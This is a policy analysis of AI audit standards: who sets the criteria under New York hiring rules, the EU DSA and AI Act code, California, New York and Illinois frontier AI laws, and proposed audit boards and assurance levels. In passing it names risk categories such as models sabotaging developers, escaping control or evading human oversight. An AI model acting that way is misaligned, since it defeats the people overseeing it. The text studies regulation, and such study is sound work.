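New York and the EU left different parts of the standard open. Anyone with the applicant numbers from a New York audit can recalculate the impact ratios in a few minutes, but can't find out which employers should have published an audit. Under the DSA, anyone can look up which platforms must be audited and notice if an audit is missing. But to know what a "positive" result means, they have to find the definition the auditor used for each obligation, and sometimes the public version of the audit doesn't include enough information to judge that definition.

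The New York gap is probably the worse of the two for outsiders. They can at least criticise a weak definition in a published DSA audit, as Solarova and colleagues did with Meta's, but they have nothing to read when an employer decides that its software is exempt. However, the New York audits that do exist contain many unflattering numbers, which are less likely when a company has a say in what the numbers measure.

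Regulators could narrow both gaps without new legislation. The Commission can issue guidance on a disputed phrase and apply it to every platform on its list. New York's department wrote the three conditions for "substantially assist" into its own rules. It could replace the condition about relative weight with one that an applicant or an inspector can observe, such as whether the recruiter sees the software's score for each applicant before deciding.

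## Who writes the standard when developers of the most advanced AI are audited?

New York City specified the calculations for its hiring audits, and the EU wrote the duties that auditors test under the Digital Services Act. Three newer US state laws let companies write more of the standard themselves. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require a large developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish and follow a document setting out its own risk thresholds, tests and safeguards. Illinois will also require an outside audit from January 2028, and the developer will have written much of what the auditor tests.

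### What developers put in their frameworks

Developers were publishing these documents, known as frontier AI frameworks, before any law required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had one in 2025. In most of them, the developer picks a few dangers and, for each one, describes a capability that would make a model seriously dangerous. It tests new models for that capability and commits to particular safeguards if a model has it. Frameworks usually also cover who makes these decisions and how the company may revise the document.

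The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. It also sorts models into tiers by capability.

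The two companies describe the biological danger in similar terms. OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful" help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. The 2025 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy set the threshold at a model that could "significantly" help people with a basic technical background. Neither threshold contains a number. Each company designs the tests, runs most of them and decides whether the results amount to meaningful or significant help.

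The companies also control revisions. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting a trust that elects some of the directors. Neither process required an outsider's agreement.

A company can still apply its own threshold against its own interests. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first it had put at that level. This meant that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI did not try to avoid the classification by arguing over whether "many" or "well-protected"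 applied, though it could have.

But OpenAI also decided what would follow. The 2025 version of its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which left those safeguards to be written later. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented preliminary evidence about Astra, along with plans for tighter security and monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on the same day that the company was rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. That expense suggests OpenAI wanted more than an easier test. Still, it was revising the standard while finding out whether its model would meet it. To tell whether the revision made the standard stricter, an outsider would have to compare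 the two versions line by line.

### When a developer withdraws a promise

Anthropic provides the clearest case of a loosened commitment. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to TIME, the new version committed Anthropic to delaying development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

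OpenAI had reserved a similar right in its 2025 framework to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

This reason has some merit, because the world may be no safer if a cautious company pauses and a reckless one takes its place. But every developer can make the same argument about every other developer, and the company that wants to move its threshold decides for itself whether the argument applies.

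The Anthropic case also shows the limits of the new laws. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said that its Frontier Compliance Framework would be its legal document, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it. It also wrote that SB 53 ensured that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it abandoned one of them, openly and with an explanation. But that commitment was in the voluntary policy, so SB 53's duties to follow the compliance framework and justify changes to it did not apply unless the framework repeated the commitment.

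A company may have good reasons to keep two documents, such as setting itself an ambitious goal in one without facing a fine for falling short. Keeping two also lets the company choose which of its promises an auditor or a prosecutor can hold it to.

### Three state laws

The three laws share a template. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how New York's governor negotiated late changes that brought the RAISE Act close to California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois kept the same definitions, thresholds and structure. All three laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and report serious incidents.

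| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

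California and New York require a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins notes. Legislators in both states considered requiring audits but did not enact the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that although California's SB 53 holds companies to their commitments, the state would have to learn of violations from journalists, whistleblowers or its attorney general's own suspicions.

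The Illinois bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Their support could mean that the audit isn't very demanding, but there are other possible reasons for it. A careful company might welcome an audit that exposes careless competitors, and a company that expects to face fifty different state laws has a reason to back a common template.

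### What must the Illinois auditor judge?

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an annual audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10. That section covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, regular summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally, and a ban on misleading statements. The audit does not directly cover the duty to report an incident within 72 hours (section 15) or whistleblower protections (section 20). An auditor could examine incident reporting indirectly, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

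Section 10 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model gets round human oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute also defines catastrophic risk, roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

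The statute leaves the content of almost all ten subjects to the developer. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" defining its thresholds and applying its safeguards, and "approaches" demands little more than "consider" or "address" would. A developer must have thresholds, but the statute doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be to reach one, which tests to run, how strong the safeguards must be, or when to stop. It defines a catastrophe by size but doesn't limit how likely one may be.

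The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and add any recommendations on how the developer could comply better. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out their duties. That could produce sharp criticism, but more of how well the company runs its system than of how much risk the system permits. No clause requires the auditor to judge whether the framework itself is good. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also reads the audit as a check of compliance with the framework requirements.

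A determined auditor has two arguments for going further. The statute defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the auditor could argue that a document incapable of doing so isn't a framework. The thresholds must also serve to identify models that "could pose a catastrophic risk". If a developer set its biological threshold at a model that designs, makes and releases a new virus with no human help, a model could give expert-level assistance, which the statute already counts as dangerous, long before reaching that threshold. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the threshold doesn't serve its statutory purpose. But these arguments work only against absurd frameworks. The auditor has little basis in the text for objecting to a threshold that is merely higher than most experts would like.

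### Which auditing standards are "generally accepted"?

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants call their rules for auditing financial statements "generally accepted auditing standards", but those rules weren't written to establish whether a company has tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge. The Act doesn't assign anyone to write standards that would fit. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has described a profession that doesn't exist.

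The nearest existing rules are probably the accountants' attestation standards, SSAE 18, which cover audits of compliance with laws and contracts. Under them, the auditor in Illinois would arguably have to test whether the developer's framework contains suitable criteria, which would make the audit stricter in that respect. If the developer promises "appropriate" safeguards for "significant" risks, two auditors could easily reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so the criteria may not be reliable enough to be suitable. An accounting firm could then ask the developer for more precise criteria or qualify its opinion.

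But SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to be an accountant. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor has to show competence, including experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A research group that has tested AI models for years may know much more about them than an accounting firm, yet have no professional rule about suitable criteria. Since the developer picks the auditor, it can choose one whose profession requires them to ask about the framework or one who is free not to ask.

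The term "best practices" could prove circular. Only a handful of developers have long experience of managing these risks, so an auditor looking for best practice will mostly find theirs. Another part of section 10 encourages this by requiring frameworks to describe how developers incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". A weak threshold that every developer shares could then pass as best practice, much as the judges Edelman studied came to accept common workplace policies.

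Better standards will be hard to write because the science behind them is unfinished. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement on the main risks. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A state official who fixed a threshold in 2026 might well get it wrong. This uncertainty is the best argument for letting developers write their own standards, but it is also a reason to doubt how much an auditor could certify about any threshold.

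### Access, conflicts of interest and redactions

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. This is better access than most outside researchers have ever had. But the statute doesn't mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wants to repeat a test may have to argue that the model counts as a "material".

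The developer can also impose security rules on the auditor, such as requiring it to read documents on the developer's premises and restricting note-taking, copying and keeping files. The developer has good reason to do this, since a leaked description of how to get past a model's safeguards could be dangerous. But accountants normally have to keep enough documentation for another experienced auditor to understand what they did and why. If the developer keeps all the evidence, nobody can easily check the auditor's work later, and it isn't obvious how the auditor can satisfy both the developer and the "generally accepted" standards.

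SB 315 forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The report must name everyone who took part in the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the developer chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire a different auditor the next year. The factories in Gujarat had the same power over their auditors, who often falsely reported that they were within the pollution limits. An AI auditor would have more reputation to lose than a small firm measuring factory pollution, but it would also lose more business if a client left, because only a few developers are large enough to need an auditor.

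The developer has 30 days after it gets the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as it safely can. It may not remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing, but there will often be a genuine security reason to redact the most embarrassing findings, such as a hole in a model's defences. The redactions in the first assessment of Facebook under its 2019 order covered the weaknesses.

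Illinois officials may not see much more than the public. The developer must give them access to the report on request, but "with redactions". Under another clause, any unredacted report the state holds is exempt from public records requests, which suggests legislators expected officials to have one. The Act doesn't specify how they would get one, although the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

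Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A developer that just meets the revenue threshold would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation, and the penalty would be negligible for the largest companies. A developer can be penalized for skipping the audit, making misleading statements or failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but not for having a weak framework, provided that the document covers the required subjects.

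### Two developers and one risk

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, train equally capable models, and both worry that a model might help untrained people make a biological weapon. Both run the same safe imitation of the task with 200 volunteers. Of the 100 without the model, 20 succeed, compared with 35 of the 100 with it, an increase of 15 percentage points. Both then release their models with the same ordinary filters.

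Their frameworks differ in one number:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase that triggers strict safeguards | 10 points | 20 points |
| Increase found in the test | 15 points | 15 points |
| Safeguards its framework requires | Strict | Ordinary |
| Safeguards it used | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Likely audit result | Material deviation | Substantial compliance |

A could owe $1 million while B owes nothing, although both models pose the same danger to the public. If an increase of 15 points is dangerous, the auditor has passed a dangerous release. If it's harmless, A could owe the money only because it was too cautious when it wrote its framework.

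A can avoid the same result next year by adding the strict safeguards, which would make its model safer, or by raising its threshold to 20 points and publishing a justification within 30 days. The auditor would check that a justification exists, but no clause requires it to judge whether the justification is convincing. Writing the justification would take a few hours, while the safeguards may be expensive and annoy legitimate users such as biologists.

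A third developer could do better than the other two by avoiding numbers. If its framework requires strict safeguards after a "meaningful" increase, its managers can decide that 15 points isn't meaningful, and the auditor would need some other standard to contradict them. Companies that take legal advice will notice that the law is hardest on the developer that makes the most precise promise.

Readers still learn from the audit that A broke its word, which people who relied on its framework deserve to know. Both frameworks are public, so anyone can also see that B allows twice as large an increase as A before it acts. A journalist could compare them in an afternoon, but the word "compliance" in B's audit summary gives no one a reason to do so.

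### Checkable promises or unexamined ones?

Supporters of these laws can fairly reply that a few years ago nobody could check any of this. A developer could publish a safety policy, ignore it and face no penalty beyond bad publicity. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and concludes that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move away from trusting companies' reports about themselves.

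*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest defence of letting companies design their own safeguards. It argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 trusts them to design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify their claims. In time, the evidence should help legislators write better rules. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, which shows how few people have this expertise but doesn't discredit the argument.

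A critic can still object that only the developer has judged the promises. Anthropic praised SB 53 for formalising practices that responsible companies already followed voluntarily. If that's accurate, those companies had to change little to comply, much like the forensic laboratories under the DNA software standard. An audit could help catch a company that stops following these practices, but it wouldn't show that they are enough.

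The closest precedent is Facebook's privacy programme under the 2012 order, for which the company also wrote the criteria. Facebook's criteria reached the public only in heavily redacted form, whereas Illinois requires AI developers to publish their frameworks, justify changes and avoid misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements isn't limited to the official framework, so it could also cover a false claim about a voluntary policy, unless the company made the claim reasonably and in good faith. But the Illinois auditor, like Facebook's, has no clear duty to look for dangers the company didn't list.

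CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, opposed adding an audit to the RAISE Act, arguing that it would impose inflexible costs without making anyone safer. The cost is a weak objection for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The doubt about safety is harder to dismiss, since no developer has yet been audited under SB 315 and the first reports can't appear before 2028.

The three laws make developers' frameworks public, so researchers can get earlier evidence by comparing the 2026 and 2027 versions with those in force when the Illinois audits begin. If developers replace numerical thresholds with vague descriptions, or move firm commitments into voluntary policies, then the threat of an audit has weakened the promises it was meant to enforce. If the thresholds stay firm or become more precise, the supporters will have a much stronger case.

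### What does the EU's code of practice fix?

European rules for the same companies give the regulator a stronger role. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can show that they do this by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

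That chapter is more specific than the American laws. Signatories must consider four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. They must define measurable levels of risk, set out in advance which levels they will accept, and explain why. They must send the European Commission's AI Office the framework and a report on each new model. But each signatory proposes both the levels and the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on this chapter, that mixes suggested wording with blank sections for the developer to fill in.

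CCIA overstated how freely companies can choose when it argued against audits by saying that the code lets providers use internal assessments instead of external ones. The code expects independent evaluators to test a model unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. A company could interpret either exception too broadly, particularly the second while qualified evaluators are scarce.

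The AI Act differs from Illinois mainly in that somebody outside the company can reject the standard. A developer that follows its framework perfectly can still break the Act if the framework doesn't adequately reduce the risk, and the Commission can demand information, arrange its own tests of the model and order changes. The Act lets the Commission fine these providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit would be €300 million, about a hundred times the largest single penalty in Illinois. Developers A and B would both have to defend their numbers to the same office. Whether this works depends on how often the office has the staff and the confidence to tell a developer that its threshold is too high.

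Thirteen independent experts, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code, and around a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could comment. The companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave those companies privileged access. It probably did, although drafters have to ask the people who run such tests whether a test is feasible. At least the experts who led the drafting wouldn't have to follow the code themselves.

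### The bill that Anthropic circulated

A developer can influence the standard even more by helping to write the law. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require a licence to evaluate models, and it would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

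Companies often propose legislation, and Anthropic had already called publicly for federal rules that were flexible and "lightweight". The advocates' point about licences also applies to Illinois, where the auditor must be competent but needs no licence. A licence wouldn't by itself change who writes the framework, but it would let the state remove a bad auditor and could come with professional rules, such as a duty to question unsuitable criteria.

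The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic responded that it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough". The new wording could matter a good deal in Illinois, because a federal law that displaced SB 315 could cancel the audits before the first one takes place.

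## Who else could write the standard, and what must the audited party contribute?

Illinois lets AI developers write their own frameworks partly because nobody else knows their models as well. This argument is much older than AI and has considerable merit. For example, a plant manager knows which valve sticks. A government rule that applies to every plant will be too strict for some and too lenient for others, and it may be out of date by the time inspectors have learned it. A company writing only for itself can also make promises specific enough for an auditor to tell when it breaks them.

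### When companies write their own plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how a government can try to use this knowledge without simply trusting the company. Under management-based regulation, a government requires each company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. Usually the company must also carry out the plan, and officials or outside auditors check the plan, the company's records or both. Governments usually regulate in other ways, either telling companies which equipment and methods to use or setting a result they must achieve, such as a limit on emissions.

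Food safety is an example. US meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Each plant lists the hazards at every stage of production and picks the points where it can control them. For each point it sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and plans what to do when a check fails. A plant that cooks chicken might choose the oven as a control point and set a minimum temperature. An inspector who compares the plant's records with its plan is therefore auditing it against criteria the plant wrote.

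Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to make the most sense when the government would find it hard to measure the results it cares about, and companies differ too much, or change too fast, for it to prescribe one method. If officials can easily measure the result, they can set a limit on it and let companies decide how to comply. By this test, employers have a weak case for writing their own standard for hiring software, because anyone with the applicant data can calculate selection rates. AI developers have a much better case, because nobody can judge their precautions by counting catastrophes, and their models change within months.

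The same analysis helps predict whether a company will act on what it learns. Suppose a company could study its processes for $150,000, with a one in ten chance of finding a change that saves $1 million. The expected saving is $100,000, less than the study's cost, so the company won't do it voluntarily. If the government requires the study and the company finds the saving, it will make the change without further pressure. Massachusetts relied on this in its law on toxic chemicals, which required companies to plan but not to carry out their plans.

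Many safety measures cost more than they save. If *M* is the company's gain from carrying out the plan and *P* is the penalty it expects for not doing so, a company that cares only about money will carry it out when

*M* > −*P*.

If strict safeguards would cost an AI developer $20 million, *M* is −$20 million, and the developer needs to expect a penalty of more than $20 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, which is too small on its own, though reputation, lawsuits and conscience may make up the difference.

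### Did the plans work?

Fourteen US states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants that had to follow such rules with plants that didn't, using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants. The regulated plants cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

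This is probably the best evidence that company-written plans can work. But the release figures come from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, which relies on plants' own reports, so part of the reduction could be a change in reporting. The states that chose these rules may also have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure. And plants often save money by wasting fewer chemicals, so their interests were closer to the public's than an AI developer's are when it considers delaying a profitable model.

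The early evidence on food safety is less encouraging. Three years after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced HACCP for fish, most processors' plans still didn't comply with the rule. The FDA could inspect each processor only once a year and usually looked at a single product line. In about half the inspections that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. The USDA had staff in every meat plant all the time, but they could check only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. These figures come from government audits in 2001 and 2002, so enforcement may have improved since. They also don't measure whether the food became safer.

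Better inspection wouldn't fully solve the problem. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company's expertise is most useful for finding hazards that outsiders would miss, which are also the hazards it can leave out of its plan with the least risk of being caught. This is a serious difficulty for any standard that depends on the company's own list of risks, including Facebook's privacy programme and the Illinois frameworks.

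A regulator can review the plan before it takes effect. Canada required fish processors to get their plans approved in advance. The United States didn't, apparently because the FDA lacked the staff. Advance approval is more useful when nobody can specify beforehand what a good plan looks like, and easier when there are few plans to read. Both conditions seem to hold for the most advanced AI. A US rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 sites, whereas only twelve AI companies had published frontier frameworks in 2025. Illinois doesn't require advance review, but one well-staffed office could read every framework before it took effect.

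### A public regulator

Officials could write the criteria themselves and leave the auditor to apply them. The best argument for this is that officials gain nothing when a company passes, and every company has to meet the same test. New York's hiring audits contain many unflattering numbers because employers can't replace the city's calculation with one they prefer.

The main weakness of having regulators write the standard is that they may know too little or act too slowly. European officials, for example, wrote the assumption about how often people drive plug-in hybrids on electricity, and it was badly wrong. Once a bad number is in the rules, companies that benefit from it have a reason to lobby against correcting it.

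But a regulator can leave most of the standard to the company and still restrict the part that matters most, as the output floor in the newer international bank rules does. In the earlier AI example, developer A set its trigger for strict safeguards at 10 percentage points and developer B at 20. A regulator could similarly require a trigger of 15 or below, leaving A free to be stricter. It would still have to choose that limit with little science to guide it.

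The regulator can also publish a recommended limit and make the company justify any departure. The FDA did this for fish processors, who could use controls other than the ones in its guidance but were responsible for establishing scientifically that those controls were adequate. This lets an unusual company use an unusual method without leaving the inspector to prove that the method is bad. However, companies may treat the optional guidance as compulsory and give up the flexibility that justified the approach.

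### An independent board

David Manheim and colleagues, in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025), think that writing standards for AI audits one at a time could do more harm than good, because it would produce many inconsistent standards that nobody follows and that soon fall behind the technology. Drawing on experience in fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and finance, they propose a permanent board to develop and keep updating audit methods.

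A board could revise a standard faster than a legislature could, and no single company would control the board. But its members would need to understand AI, and many people who do have worked for the developers or might want to. The board would also need legal backing, because a developer could otherwise ignore a standard it disliked.

The closest precedent is in US finance. For decades the auditors' professional body, the AICPA, wrote the standards for audits of public companies. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave the job to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five full-time members and must approve its standards. Exactly two members must be current or former certified public accountants. The board also inspects audit firms and can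 punish them. Compulsory fees, mostly from public companies, fund the board, so a company can't withdraw its funding when it dislikes a standard.

Financial auditing is an inexact precedent for AI. Before 2002, auditors wrote the auditing standards, not the companies they audited, and those standards mostly concern how auditors should work. A separate private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has written the criteria for the accounts themselves since 1973. A board for AI would have to set both kinds of standard or share the work with another body. If it only told auditors how to collect evidence, developers could keep choosing the thresholds.

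Research on audit quality since 2002 is fairly favourable to the new system. Some foreign governments didn't allow the PCAOB to inspect auditors in their countries, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate their earnings less. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that when inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to give more adverse opinions on controls. It gave more of them to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so it wasn't just being harsher with everyone.

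Both studies measure the effect of inspecting auditors, not the effect of changing who writes their standards. The PCAOB began in 2003 by temporarily adopting the profession's existing standards, and it was still replacing some of them in 2024. Sarbanes-Oxley also restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to clients and made executives certify their accounts. The improvement is therefore hard to credit to a change in who wrote the standards. More likely, auditors did better work because somebody had started to check it, much as they did in the Gujarat experiment.

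The PCAOB still often finds that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions. It reported this problem in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It deliberately picks many riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. The board has also had trouble with its own independence. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that partly concerned its use of stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. Some of that information came from people who had moved from the board to the firm. Congress can also abolish the board. In May 2025 the House voted to do so and transfer its duties to the SEC, but that provision didn't become law.

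### The auditor

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would leave much more to the auditor. They want auditors to verify a developer's claims and to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. They also want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria, instead of only validating those the company chose, and to adjust the scope as issues emerge.

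The best reason not to fix an audit's scope in advance is that the auditor learns where the problems are while doing the work. A developer's main chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions isn't. A company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, on a less secure system. Or it may relax a filter a week after the auditor tested it. In each case the auditor can be right about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. If the contract has already fixed the scope, an auditor who notices the internal model may have no right to examine it.

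Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four groups and compare them with what developers' policies cover. The policies fully covered only information security, and partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, and social harms such as addiction. An auditor who checked a developer only against its own policy would leave the same gaps.

The proposal also includes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

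| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see and do | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system from outside, read some internal documents, and rely on company statements for much else | Yes |
| 2: Moderate | Months at least | See part of the inside of key systems, interview staff, read decision records and repeat some of the company's own tests | A near-term goal for leading developers |
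| 3: High | Several years | Inspect models' internals fully, monitor more of the company continuously and examine any area of concern | No |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Understand all the company's systems, hardware and governance well enough to detect active deception | No |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. The highest level should let an auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

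Like an accountant's "reasonable assurance", the levels describe how much the auditor examined and how sure it is, not how demanding its criteria are. A level 4 audit could therefore establish beyond serious doubt that a developer follows a very lax policy. The auditor can prevent this only by using its freedom to apply other criteria, and a developer that chooses its auditor can look for one that won't do so.

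Brundage and colleagues see this danger and propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, so their plan relies on an independent board as well. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work from compulsory audits. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but their point about internal models doesn't depend on that recommendation.

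### What California and Virginia have decided

California adopted two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an AI auditor as an "independent verification organization". The agency must publish the requirements by January 1, 2028. Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, so the auditor drafts its own criteria and the agency decides whether the auditor qualifies.

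The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the requirements. The law says these groups must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts", but it doesn't fix how many seats each gets or who else must attend. The agency is also supposed to consult other parties, including consumer, labour and civil society groups, "as appropriate", but it could comply without giving any of them a seat on a working group.

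Requiring the working groups to include engineers from competing companies should make it harder for one developer to adapt the standard to its own products. It won't help much if all the developers share a weakness or want the same loophole. But the working groups only advise, while the agency writes the requirements and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. The agency can therefore overrule the engineers if it has the expertise and is willing to.

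An earlier version of the bill gave the state a larger role. It included a state commission on AI standards and safety, and audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as state law, according to a California Assembly analysis. Neither is in the final text. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the organisation Fathom as the source of the bill, and a Fathom representative contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

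Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but they have some reason to. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified by the agency counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. This also gives developers a reason to look for a favourable auditor, and the law lets them choose and pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If the state approves five organisations with different metrics, a developer that can predict how each would judge its model can pick the most favourable one. In the earlier calculation, a free choice among five sound criteria reduced the reader's confidence in a pass from 82% to 60%.

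The second law, AB 1405, covers more auditors but regulates the criteria less. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law must join a public register from January 2029. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. They must also disclose which standards they use, though they may redact trade secrets. Accountants can meet many of the law's requirements by following their profession's attestation standards, which include a test of whether the criteria are suitable, but other auditors have no equivalent duty.

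AB 1405 requires the auditor to state the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything "within the scope of the audit" that it didn't assess. So if a company includes its chatbot in the scope but leaves out its hiring software, the auditor must disclose any part of the chatbot it failed to examine but needn't mention the hiring software. The auditor gives this report to the company, and neither is required to publish it.

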